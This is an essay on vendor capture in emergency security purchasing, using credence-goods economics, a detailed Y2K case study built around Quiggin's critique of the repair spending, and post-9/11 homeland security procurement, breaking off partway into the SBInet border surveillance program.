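# Vendor Capture in Emergency Technology Policy: How to Separate Security Advice from Sales

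## Why governments rely on sellers for security advice

Public bodies buy much of their security from private firms, and the firm that sells the protection is often the one that described the danger. A managed security service provider, a company that guards other organizations' computers for a fee, routinely inspects a client's systems, tells the client how likely an attack is, and offers a contract to prevent one. The client usually hired the company because nobody on its own staff could judge the risk. Ke, Hui and Yue built an economic model of such a company in *Information Security as a Credence Good* and found that it gains by overstating the danger to clients whose real risk is low.

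Governments that rely on sellers for security advice can become subject to vendor capture, in which a public body's choices come to serve a seller because the seller supplies the advice, tests or staff behind them. Vendor capture does not require bribery or dishonesty. It happens most easily under an emergency mandate, an official order to adopt a security measure, issued under time pressure after a shock or before a deadline.

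### Regulatory capture, lobbying and fraud

The better-known idea is regulatory capture. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products and fixed prices. One of his examples was quotas on imported oil, which were meant to protect the American supply in case of war and cost the country $5 billion or more a year. He pointed out that a tariff would have served defense more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits. Refiners preferred quotas, he thought, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

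Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars diagnose capture far too readily. They want anyone alleging it to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it. Showing that an industry profits from a rule is not enough, since a mistake or a good policy could produce the same profit. They also think capture comes in degrees, and that a weakly captured rule can still leave the public better off than no rule.

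Vendor capture needs a test that does not depend on intent. A company can believe in its product, an official can try hard to buy well, and the purchase can still follow the company's view of the problem because the official had no other view to compare it with. This resembles what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), meaning the control over government rules that participants gain through excessive, costly information. Her main case is pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where industry groups file comment after comment, public interest groups run out of money to answer them, and the agency ends up with one side's facts. Wagner stresses that this happens even to officials who are determined to resist, and even when the dominant participants are not trying to manipulate anyone.

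The agencies Wagner describes have too much information, while a security buyer more often has too little, most of it from the seller. The two situations are more alike than they seem, because in both one party supplies most of the material, and Wagner includes secrecy among the things that make information harder for everyone else to get.

Vendor capture is harder to spot than ordinary lobbying, which officials recognize as a request for a decision. In vendor capture, the seller's view reaches them as technical work, such as a risk assessment, a list of requirements or a test result. Outside firms do a great deal of such work. In *Safeguarding the Homeland*, her testimony to a US Senate committee, Tillipman (2024) cited more than $500 billion in federal commitments for consulting services over fiscal years 2019 to 2023, over half of it from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.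 Procurement law has rules for cases where an adviser has a stake in the outcome, known as organizational conflicts of interest.

Fraud requires deception. Tillipman also cites an allegation that a former partner at the accounting firm PwC, who advised the Australian government on laws against tax avoidance, shared confidential information from that work to help sell avoidance schemes to large companies. Investigators can look for a breach like that, but in vendor capture everyone involved may have followed the rules.

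Some sellers give good advice. If an expert with nothing to sell would have recommended the same purchase, the seller's profit is ordinary payment for something useful, and the purchase is not a case of vendor capture.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists call products that put buyers in this position credence goods. Even after using a credence good, the buyer cannot judge whether it was needed or whether it worked. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts these goods with petrol, which buyers know before they pay for it, clothes, which they have to inspect first, and wine, which they have to drink to learn whether it is good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods to an older list of product types, with repair services as a typical example.

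The standard model comes from *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A customer has either a minor problem or a major one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, while an expensive one cures both. For example, a car may need either oil or a new engine. If the customer needed oil but got an engine (this is called overtreatment), he drives away satisfied and never learns that he overpaid. He finds out that something went wrong only if he needed the engine and got oil.

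In a hypothetical example, new settings would fix a government server's security weakness in four cases out of five, and in the fifth the server would have to be replaced.

| | New settings | Replacement server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Price to the agency | $12,000 | $100,000 |
| Seller's profit | $2,000 | $20,000 |

Over five typical jobs, an honest seller bills $148,000 and earns $28,000. A seller who recommends replacement every time bills $500,000 and earns $100,000. The agency pays the second seller $352,000 too much, of which $280,000 goes to work that nobody needed. All five servers are secure either way. An audit of the invoices would find nothing wrong, because the agency can check that five new machines arrived.

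This result depends on the extra profit from the replacement. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a seller who earns the same margin on either treatment has no reason to mislead. In the example, a flat $5,600 profit per job would remove the temptation and leave the honest seller's total bill and earnings unchanged. But this works only if the customer can see which treatment he got and knows what each one costs the seller, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the second assumption very strong. Security software fits this model badly because an extra copy costs its maker almost nothing, so nearly the whole price is margin, while advice to change some settings and buy nothing earns little.

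The real-world evidence that buyers' ignorance costs them money comes from other trades. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary.

Getting a second opinion partly solves the problem of relying on a seller for advice. In the model by Ke and colleagues, clients who can cheaply consult a third party can keep the provider honest by checking only some of its high quotes. This result fails when the clients' systems connect through the provider, so that a break-in at one can harm the others. The provider then wants fewer clients and prefers those who pay most, so it quotes everyone the high price, and clients with little at risk go without its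 protection. The model is not based on data, but government departments often share networks and suppliers, so the connected case is probably the one that applies to them.

### What would have happened anyway

Security buyers often cannot tell whether a measure worked, because its purpose is to prevent something from happening. They would need to know what would have happened without it. A year without a detected break-in could mean that the defense held, that nobody attacked, or that somebody got in unnoticed.

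Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, compares a burglar alarm with a gate. Anyone can test a gate by kicking it, but the owner of an alarm can't easily check that it reduces burglaries, only that it beeps. Hiring a burglar to try it would show little, because the next burglar may be cleverer and will look for any remaining gap. Grigg quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who compared the problem to testing a box with a light that should go on when there is a unicorn in the room.

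The value of a security product is easy to calculate if the inputs are known. Grigg writes the benefit as *Cp(S + s − sS)*, where *C* is the cost of an attack, *p* is its probability, and *S* and *s* are the fractions by which the product reduces the cost and the probability. If an attack would cost an agency $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of happening in a given year, a product that cuts that chance by 40 percent without changing the damage is worth $200,000 a year. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, the product is worth $20,000 a year. The agency rarely knows the true probability and often relies on the seller's estimate.

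Agencies also can't quickly learn from experience whether a security product works. If an agency has a 5 percent chance of a break-in each year and an effective product cuts that to 3 percent, the agency will probably get through any given year unharmed whether or not its product works. Even across a hundred agencies, the difference would be about five break-ins versus about three, which could easily be due to chance.

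### What an emergency adds

Emergencies make this reliance worse, partly because officials have less time. Wagner observes that information capture becomes more severe when time is short, and that agency staff may then be relieved to have industry write the rules for them. Security purchases have the same problem, because an official who must decide in three weeks cannot use an independent assessment that takes two months. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms, a costly second diagnosis in effect ties the customer to whoever made the first one.

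Governments often waive competitive bidding in an emergency, which shuts out a seller's rivals, who have the best reason to tell an agency that the seller is wrong. Even with competitive bidding, sellers of the same kind of product will dispute each other's quality and price, but none of them gains by telling the agency that it could do without the product.

Governments are short of in-house experts before any emergency, and the shortage matters more during one. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that agencies cannot gather the knowledge they need to regulate fast-moving technology, and cites research identifying this as one reason they turn to the industry's own experts. He expects large technology firms to shape the AI rules meant to constrain them. He proposes writing fewer new rules and relying on general law. This is a serious position on regulation, but it is less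 help to a government that has to protect its own computers and decide whether to buy something.

Secrecy is the hardest of these conditions to remove, because publishing the details of a weakness may help attackers. But if only a few officials and the seller's staff have seen the evidence, outside experts cannot dispute it. Officials who expect more blame for an attack than for a wasted purchase will seldom insist on waiting for outside review.

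### Three claims inside one recommendation

A seller's recommendation usually contains three separate claims. Suppose a company warns a ministry that criminals are stealing staff passwords and offers software that watches for intruders. The threat claim is that the thefts are real and serious enough to act on. The remedy claim is that monitoring software is the right kind of answer, rather than, say, a much cheaper second login step. The product claim is that this company's software will catch intruders on this ministry's computers.

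A seller's claim that a threat exists needs different evidence from its claims about the cause or the remedy. A dramatic, well-documented attack supports the first claim but does little to support the others, and in the alarm that follows, officials can easily take those on trust.

Sellers are most worth listening to about the threat itself. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (2018) describes how security companies collect data from sensors on their customers' networks, combine it with their own research and information from others, and deliver the result to organizations that could not gather or use it themselves. A company that watches thousands of networks will often see a new kind of attack before a government does. It has a motive to exaggerate what it sees, but that alone does not show that it has done so. An agency that ignored all sellers would lose some of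 its earliest warnings.

A seller recommending a remedy knows its own kind of product well but has little reason to study cheaper alternatives, so its advice can be biased even when it is honest. On the choice of remedy, an official gains most from asking someone who sells something else or sells nothing.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much sellers know about their products. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) lists things a security vendor knows about itself that a buyer can hardly verify when signing a contract, including its past incidents, its staffing and how diligently it fixes flaws in its own systems. Grigg doubts that this advantage goes very far, and argues that sellers also lack the information to say how much security they provide. Both can be true, because a vendor knows its product's defects better than any customer does but may still have no idea how many attacks the product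 will prevent.

How much vendors will pay if a product fails is one indication of how confident they are in it. *Cyber warranties* examined 15 warranties from security companies. The warranties shifted little of the risk away from the buyer, but their terms did make the companies disclose some of their products' limitations.

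## Year 2000 computer repairs and whether they were needed

In the late 1990s governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars repairing the Year 2000 problem (also called Y2K or the millennium bug), a fault in the way computers stored dates. The deadline was fixed at midnight on December 31, 1999, and some of the firms that forecast the damage also advised clients on how to avoid it. Little went wrong that night, either in countries that had spent heavily or in those that had not. Security buyers rarely get such a comparison, and people who took part in the repairs still disagree about what it proves.

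### The two-digit date

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, such as 65 for 1965. Later programmers kept the format out of habit and to stay compatible with older systems, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Year 2000 Problem*. Computers that stored years this way could not distinguish 2000 from 1900.

Suppose a program pays a pension to anyone aged 65 or over, and calculates age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from the last two digits of the current year. For a woman born in 1934, it would calculate 99 − 34 = 65 in 1999 and pay her. In January 2000 it would calculate 00 − 34 = −34 and stop her pension. A program that stored ages without a minus sign would record her age as 34 and also stop paying, with nothing on the screen to suggest a date error.

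One common repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and added a rule for reading them. With a dividing line at 30, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It then calculates the woman's age as 2000 − 1934 = 66, and she gets her money. A dividing line at 50 would not have helped her, because the program would have read her birth year as 2034. So repairers had to know what each date was for before they changed it, and then test the result. The telephone company AT&T had some 500 million lines of code to review, according to *The Year 2000* (1998), a draft report by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Testing often made up more than half of the final cost.

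Some of the errors appeared before 2000. The OECD cites a survey in which 31 percent of responding Australian firms had already had Y2K trouble by the end of 1997. Banks could not issue credit cards that expired after 1999, and one health insurer had problems with a system that cut compensation two years after an injury.

Chips inside lifts, power stations and medical devices were a further worry, because at first nobody knew which of them depended on the date. The OECD put the number of installed chips as high as 25 billion and reported expert estimates that 1 to 3 percent of them, or 250 to 750 million, would fail.

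### Who forecast the damage and who sold the repairs

The consultant Peter de Jager gets much of the credit for starting the alarm. Smith recounts in *Y2K*, a newspaper retrospective written ten years after the event, that de Jager published a 1993 article in *Computerworld* headlined "Doomsday". The most widely quoted cost estimate came from Gartner, a firm that sells technology research and advice. Gartner multiplied lines of code by a cost per line and estimated that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion.

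Estimates for the United States alone differed by a factor of more than five. The OECD collected these:

| Who made the estimate | Main business | US cost, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Cap Gemini | Computer consultancy | $520 |
| Bank of Montreal and Harris Bank | Banking | $240 |
| Gartner | Technology research and advice | $150–200 |
| DRI | Economic forecasting | $119 |
| International Data Corp. | Technology market research | $115 |
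| Goldman Sachs | Investment banking | $95 |

The US Commerce Department later put actual American spending at about $100 billion. Firms that sold repairs were estimating the size of their own market, and the highest figure came from a consultancy. But the next highest came from a bank with no repairs to sell, so self-interest can't explain all of the error. The OECD advised readers to treat the consultancies' surveys with care because the firms were often interested parties, but it used them anyway, since governments were only beginning to run their own.

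In October 1998 the US Senate's special committee on Y2K heard from Lou Marcoccio, a research director at Gartner, whose testimony appears in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999). Gartner had surveyed 15,000 companies in 87 countries, and Marcoccio said it also had tens of thousands of clients. He sorted countries into four groups by how prepared they were. He expected 15 percent of companies in the best group, which included Australia and Canada, to have at least one critical system fail, compared with two-thirds in the worst group. He also told the senators that a mid-sized organization needed 30 months on average to repair its critical systems. Only 450 days remained, about half that time, so organizations that had not yet begun seemed bound to miss the deadline.

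Much of the repair work went to contractors and to the makers of tools that searched code for dates. Young (2000), who had managed such projects for most of three years, recalled in *Reflection on Y2K* that contractors' prices kept climbing as the deadline approached and that some stopped taking orders. A few companies that had finished early sold their methods to others. Lawyers vetted what companies told outsiders about their readiness. Software Productivity Research's worldwide cost estimate of $1.6 trillion, the highest of all, included $300 billion for litigation and damages. Young recalled industry projections that legal bills would be double the cost of the repairs.

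Sellers also sometimes understated the risk, especially in their own products. When the oil company Shell asked the makers of equipment on its largest tankers about embedded chips, they said fewer than 10 percent were likely to have a date fault. A third party that Shell then hired to run tests found faults in more than 20 percent of the shipboard systems and suspected faults in about 10 percent more.

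A date fault in a chip rarely stopped the machine. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, found that "failure" in power and telephone equipment often meant only that managers received incorrect information. It concluded that too few people had asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), testing had cut the predicted failure rate for embedded chips from 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent by the last quarter of 1999. For 25 billion chips, this lowered the number of predicted failures from at least 500 million to 250,000.

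### What governments ordered

On February 4, 1998, President Clinton signed the main American order on the problem, Executive Order 13073, which the White House published as *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998). This emergency mandate required federal agencies to make sure that "no critical Federal program experiences disruption" and required their heads to give the work the highest priority. It did not require them to compare the cost of a repair with the harm it would prevent. The order also created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Its chair, John Koskinen, had to oversee the agencies' progress and act as the government's chief spokesperson on the subject.

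In May 1997, only 21 percent of the federal government's more than 6,000 critical systems were ready, according to the White House's *11th Quarterly Report*. The budget office's estimate of the federal cost rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to over $5 billion in May 1998, and eventually reached $8.34 billion. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money.

Officials also urged private firms to act. The Council and the Small Business Administration ran two "Y2K Action Weeks" for the country's 23 million small businesses. In an April 1999 statement, which the Co-Intelligence Institute reproduced, Clinton warned that too many small businesses would not be ready unless they acted immediately. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect companies that shared Y2K information in good faith, and another in 1999 to discourage frivolous lawsuits.

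Australia's federal government ran a similar program with a budget of A$544 million, of which A$530 million went to repairs in its own agencies and the rest to promoting repairs elsewhere. Its estimates of spending across the whole economy were much less stable. In June 1999 it expected Australian business to spend about A$21 billion, according to Scoop's *Good progress on Commonwealth Year 2000 (Y2K) Preparations*. Scoop also reported that by September Senator Ian Campbell, the government's spokesman on the subject, was describing A$12 billion to A$15 billion as "an important investment". The official figure after the event was A$12 billion.

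### A quiet night almost everywhere

Shortly before the deadline, President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns" in the United States but remained concerned about other countries, CBS News reported in *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. The president's Y2K council staffed a monitoring center around the clock from December 30 to January 3, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

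The Senate Special Committee listed failures including delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, a degraded spy satellite system, trouble with 911 calls in several places and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. It counted hundreds of reported problems, none of which caused serious disruption. The true number was certainly higher, because companies had no reason to publicize faults they could fix quietly. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

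Large failures would have been harder to hide than small ones, and nobody found any in the places that had caused the most concern. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, a British group called Taskforce 2000 advised travelers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Governments in Eastern Europe, which had more pressing concerns, did very little. According to a later Australian government report, a Slovenian weekly magazine appeared with the wrong publication date.

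Small businesses in the countries that took the problem seriously offer a second comparison. A survey described in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Year 2000 Problem, Australia, Oct 1998* (1999) found that 93 percent of Australian businesses knew about the problem but just under 60 percent had acted or intended to. Six months before the deadline, only a little over a third of all businesses had finished, according to the Bureau's *Year 2000 Problem, Australia, Jun 1999* (1999). The American Council received relatively few reports of failures among small firms, though it admitted it had no good way to count them.

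### Quiggin's case for fix on failure

The Australian economist John Quiggin makes the most thorough argument that the repairs were mostly unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he accepts that the work prevented some minor problems and had some side benefits, but concludes that most of the money was wasted. He had said much the same in newspaper columns before the deadline, so he was defending his own prediction, but he had made it when it could still have proved wrong.

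Programs have always had bugs, and where a failure would be intolerable, engineers build in independent backups. In most other cases people wait until a program breaks and then repair it, which Quiggin calls fix on failure. The alternative in the late 1990s was to check everything in advance. He thinks there were only two good reasons to do that. Embedded chips might fail in places where nobody could easily repair them, or so many systems might fail at once that repairers could not cope.

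Quiggin thought the first danger was never plausible, because a chip that depended on the correct date would already have failed whenever somebody changed its battery and reset its clock. He writes that advocates of a large program accepted fairly readily that such devices were basically immune, but did not reconsider whether the rest of the program was still worth its cost.

Quiggin uses Gartner's own figures to answer the concern that many systems would fail at once. Gartner expected 35 percent of failures during 1999, only about 10 percent on January 1, 2000, and 55 percent over the rest of 2000. By that estimate, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. Many organizations, some of them poorly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, and none had reported the failure of a critical system, so the estimate implied no critical failures in 2000 either.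 Quiggin concludes that by the middle of 1999 officials had enough evidence to choose a cheaper course.

That calculation is a little too simple. If critical failures occurred at random and the expected number for 1999 was two, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing none, and the forecast for 2000 would then be about four. Even four such failures would have fallen far short of the collapse people feared. A more serious objection is that many of the systems that got through 1999 had already been repaired, so their record does not show how unrepaired systems would have behaved.

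Quiggin's best evidence is that Italy, Eastern Europe and most small businesses had done little to prepare but had no serious trouble. He quotes the American Council's final report, in which Koskinen's staff explained that over 70 percent of companies in earlier surveys had experienced Y2K glitches and that the public had noticed almost none of them. The Council offered this to help explain why small firms had reported so few problems. Quiggin takes it as evidence that most small firms had successfully used fix on failure.

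He would still have checked a few critical systems in advance. Suppose an office has 200 programs, and checking each one costs $2,000, or $400,000 in all. If ten would fail and each failure would cost $5,000 to repair and work around, waiting costs $50,000. But if one of the programs pays pensions and its failure would cost $5 million, checking it is worth $2,000 even if the chance of failure is only one in a thousand. The office should check the pension program and repair the others only if they fail.

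### Why overspending was safer than underspending

Quiggin finds that lobbying by the people who profited from Y2K work explains little of the spending. By the end of the 1990s a sizable group was making money from the work, but he found no extensive lobbying. In his account, the sellers amplified an existing worry and took advantage of it.

He puts more weight on blame. The choice looked roughly like this to an official or a manager:

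| | The threat turns out small | The threat turns out serious |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Nobody can show that the money was wasted | Credit for preventing a disaster |
| Fix on failure | Modest credit for saving money | Blame, and possibly a lawsuit |

Checking everything was the safer choice for an official whether or not the bug was serious. If nothing happened, he could credit the repairs. If he waited and systems failed, he would have had to explain to a jury why he had ignored a well-known danger that he could have paid to remove. Quiggin adds that too few people were willing to voice skepticism because it benefited society as a whole while the skeptic bore the risks.

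Young describes the same incentives from inside the projects. Some companies began work only when their directors discovered they could be personally liable for damages. He sums up the job as "all guts, no glory if we succeeded, and all blame had we failed". Most of the lawsuits people feared never came, and nobody sued officials for spending too much.

Quiggin argues that English-speaking countries spent much more eagerly than others because they feared lawsuits. Those countries rely more on private suits to decide who pays for harm. But some countries outside the English legal tradition also spent heavily. The Senate committee cited analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Sweden ranked first among 50 countries in the International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of spending, which adjusts for how many automated systems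 a country has. Blame probably mattered in those countries too, but it can't have worked mainly through the courts.

Even if officials acted out of fear of blame, sellers could still have influenced them, because vendor capture does not depend on lobbying. An official who fears blame wants an authority to point to, and in 1998 the most detailed forecasts came from firms that advised on the remedy. The threat claim was sound, since two-digit dates did cause errors, but governments mostly took on trust the remedy claim that nearly everything needed checking before the deadline. For a small business owner who knew nothing about software, the check was a credence good, because even a January without failures could not show whether it had been needed.

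### The replies

Defenders of the spending make three main replies to Quiggin, and the comparison between prepared and unprepared places bears on each of them differently.

Many programmers object that they found real faults. De Jager insists that organizations spent the money because their systems had stopped working when set to "00". When Quiggin returned to the subject in *Y2K*, 25 years after the rollover, several former programmers replied in the comments. One had found problems in medical laboratory software that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. He explained that blood samples spoil, so even a short failure would have left a backlog of urgent tests. Another had worked on a government project where staff might check a hundred programs without finding a fault, then find one of unknown importance in the next. A 2009 retrospective in Slate recounts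 that American utility companies told the Senate their work had prevented widespread failures.

Italy's uneventful rollover does not disprove these reports, and Quiggin accepts them. He agrees that the repairs succeeded in large organizations with critical systems that relied on correct dates, but he objects that everyone else received the same advice. He sat on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, and it was told to check even whether its microwave ovens were compliant.

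The defenders' second reply is that Italy and Eastern Europe were less exposed than they looked and could use other people's work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center makes this argument in the most detail. In 1996, estimates of the repair cost ran from $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few pennies because automated tools improved. Repairing AT&T's 500 million lines would cost $500 million at a dollar a line, but $15 million at three cents. Late starters also learned from the early ones which kinds of equipment they could safely ignore.

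The Senate committee added that countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized. Many had turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others had extra staff ready to run things by hand. In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000), who ran the British group that had warned travelers away from Italy, argued that Italian and Spanish corporations had treated Y2K as a global problem even though their governments said little about it. He thought Eastern European countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed.

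Quiggin answers most of these arguments. Computers were widespread in Italy, though there were fewer than in the United States. Countries that relied on old machines and old code should have had more date faults than countries with modern systems. If countless devices each needed their own check, no country could have relied on checks done elsewhere. If countries could rely on others' work, Australia could have waited and done the same. Defenders can fairly reply that some countries had to go first, but that would justify early spending by a few leaders, not by every country that could afford it. The Center's index also weakens its case. After adjusting for how many systems each country had, it ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper tools could explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it.

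The argument that those who prepared little benefited from others' repairs is harder to apply to small businesses, because millions of them did nothing and so had little to borrow. But they also had simple systems and could write invoices by hand for a week. Their experience supports a fix-on-failure approach for other small organizations, but it is little evidence that a bank could do the same.

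The last reply is that the spending was insurance. Guenier wrote that a homeowner whose house does not burn down has not wasted the premium. He also pointed out that insurers, whose business is judging risk, had refused to cover Y2K except on nearly impossible terms. This is evidence that people with no repairs to sell also took the threat seriously. But no comparison of outcomes could count against the insurance argument, because it justifies the spending whether or not anything goes wrong. It also doesn't show that the amount spent was reasonable, and Guenier himself allowed that companies had perhaps spent too much.

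Defenders add that the money bought modern equipment. Many organizations made their first complete list of the computers they owned, and the US Postal Service rebuilt its information systems. An Irish banking official credited the preparations with easing the later switch to the euro. These benefits were real, but the Commerce Department noted that part of the spending brought forward purchases that organizations would have made eventually. The benefit of those purchases was only that they came a few years sooner, and measuring it would require an estimate of what organizations would have bought without Y2K.

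Nobody made that estimate, and the figures people quote for waste are guesses. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on Y2K committees, told Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent. The technology writer Robert X. Cringely told Smith that probably about half was wasted, though he thought the work had to be done.

### How much a quiet night can prove

Officials in the prepared countries treated the uneventful rollover as proof that their programs had worked, while skeptics treated it as proof that the threat had been small. The short calculation below, which uses percentages invented for illustration, shows why the rollover in those countries is weak evidence for either view and why the rollover in unprepared countries is much stronger evidence.

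Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely, before midnight, that the threat is serious or that it is small. In a country that has repaired its systems, a quiet night is 90 percent likely even if the threat is serious, because the repairs should have dealt with it. If the threat is small, a quiet night is 95 percent likely. After seeing one, the observer should believe that the threat was small with a probability of

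0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51.

He started at 50 percent and has moved to about 51. In a country that made no repairs, a quiet night would be only 10 percent likely if the threat were serious and still 95 percent likely if it were small. The same calculation gives

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.90.

His belief that the threat was small has gone from 50 to about 90 percent.

The defenders' point about borrowed fixes changes this calculation. If countries like Italy had repaired much of what mattered with little publicity, a quiet night there might have been 50 percent likely even under a serious threat. The observer then ends at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 percent. Whether Italy's experience is strong or fairly weak evidence therefore depends on what Italy had actually done. Adding more countries would help only if they had prepared independently of one another, and many late starters used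 the same tools and advice.

The Senate committee found that outsiders had known little about how automated other countries were or how far their repairs had gone. Governments had issued travel warnings and partly carried out plans to evacuate embassies based on this limited information, but nobody seems to have gathered the records that would have settled the question afterward.

### No comparison of costs and benefits, and an official skeptic

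Neither government weighed costs against benefits afterward. Australia's final report ran to 17 pages, and Quiggin found no attempt at such an analysis in it. The American Council's report, about 30 pages without its appendices, mostly summarized the Council's work and briefly answered critics. The Senate committee judged that "the level of effort was justified", but it relied on testimony and research received in 1998 and early 1999, including high estimates of chip failures that testing had overturned by the end of 1999. Even a rough break-even analysis, which estimates how much harm the repairs had to prevent to repay their cost, would have been more informative than the committee's assurance.

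The people who could have asked for a review of whether the Year 2000 repairs were needed had little reason to. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion had overseen the work and promoted it in public, so its final report described its own performance. Few politicians had opposed the program, and Quiggin observes that when nobody has opposed a policy, nobody gains much from showing afterward that it cost too much. Slate found in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had looked into the question since the Senate's Year 2000 committee closed.

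Quiggin's main proposal is to give somebody the job of disagreeing. His model is the Catholic Church's Promotor Fidei, or devil's advocate, who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. The Church created the office because canonization attracts enthusiastic supporters and few opponents. Quiggin points out that Pope John Paul II abolished it in 1983 and then canonized more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. Courts apply the same principle when they guarantee a lawyer even to a defendant whom everyone believes guilty.

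An official skeptic would change the incentives in the table above. A manager who argued for fix on failure in 1998 risked blame, whereas a skeptic making the same argument would be doing the job, and colleagues could not take it as carelessness. With access to agency records, a skeptic could have asked in mid-1999 how many critical systems had failed so far, and why an office with no date-dependent systems was testing its microwave ovens. The skeptic would need to be independent of the body that ran the program and of any firm that sold the repairs.

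Quiggin also wants governments to evaluate preventive programs after they end and to rely less on lawsuits to assign blame. He doubts that all of these changes together would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but he thinks they might have reduced the total and moved some of the money from date repairs to general disaster preparation.

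## What the United States bought after the September 11 attacks

Spending on Year 2000 repairs stopped soon after the deadline passed. The attacks of September 11, 2001, in which al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, began a much longer period of emergency buying. This time hardly anyone disputed the threat. Officials had to decide which equipment would prevent another attack, and many of the people who understood the equipment worked for the companies that made it.

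Four purchases from the decade after the attacks show how the government's emergency buying went: a surveillance system for the Mexican border, radiation detectors for ports, and two kinds of machine that screened airline passengers for explosives. They are not a representative sample, because auditors and congressional committees look hardest at purchases that go wrong. But that scrutiny left a good record of who advised the government and who sold to it.

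### Money arrived faster than staff

The federal government spent $15.9 billion on homeland security in 2001, before the attacks, and more than twice that in 2002, according to the Stimson Center study *Counterterrorism Spending*. Spending peaked at $74 billion in 2009 and totaled about $979 billion from 2002 to 2017. These figures are approximate because the White House budget office let each agency decide which of its programs counted.

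Within a week of the attacks, Congress approved $40 billion in emergency funds for recovery, security and the military response. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security took over about 182,000 employees and $38 billion from ten existing agencies. The department later accounted for about half of all homeland security spending, and it spent two-thirds of that on aviation and border security.

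The department also gave states and cities billions of dollars in grants for radios, protective suits, vehicles and other equipment. States had to pass most of their main grant on to local governments within weeks, and recipients lost whatever they had not spent when the grant period ended. Suppose a county has $200,000 left and three months to spend it. The county gains nothing by returning the money, so almost any useful equipment it can order in time is better than none. A product that a seller has in stock then has an advantage over a cheaper measure, such as training, that takes a year to organize.

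The department could spend money sooner than it could hire people to write requirements. A requirement is a written statement of what the equipment must do and how well. An official who has specified that a sensor must detect a walking person at five miles, nine times out of ten, in rain, can compare rival products and refuse to pay for one that fails. Writing such a requirement takes someone who knows both the work and the technology. *Homeland Security Acquisitions*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, records GAO's doubt that the department had an adequate workforce for its purchases.

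### SBInet and the invitation to industry

In January 2006 hundreds of company representatives packed a Washington auditorium to hear about a plan to secure the country's borders. Michael Jackson, the deputy secretary of homeland security, told them his invitation was unusual because he wanted them to come back and "tell us how to do our business". According to Government Executive's *DHS asks industry to help secure borders* (2006), he said the government had never had a credible plan for controlling the whole southwestern border. He asked whether satellites could watch remote areas and whether contractors could transport the migrants that agents caught, though he asked for ideas that had already been shown to work.

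The technology part of the plan was called SBInet, short for Secure Border Initiative network. It was meant to link cameras, radar, and heat and motion sensors to the agents who patrolled the border. Two earlier surveillance programs had failed to do this.

In April 2006 the department asked bidders to propose a border control strategy along with the products and management to carry it out, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Risk Management Advisory for the SBInet Program Initiation* (2006). The department's central objective for the system was to "detect entries, identify and classify, respond, resolve", and the auditors pointed out that nobody could practically measure success at that. In September the department chose Boeing and signed a contract that left most of the tasks to be negotiated later. Early forecasts of the program's value ran from $8 billion to $30 billion.

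Boeing became a lead systems integrator, a company that designs a large system for the government, chooses its parts and puts them together. Boeing's job also included operating the system.

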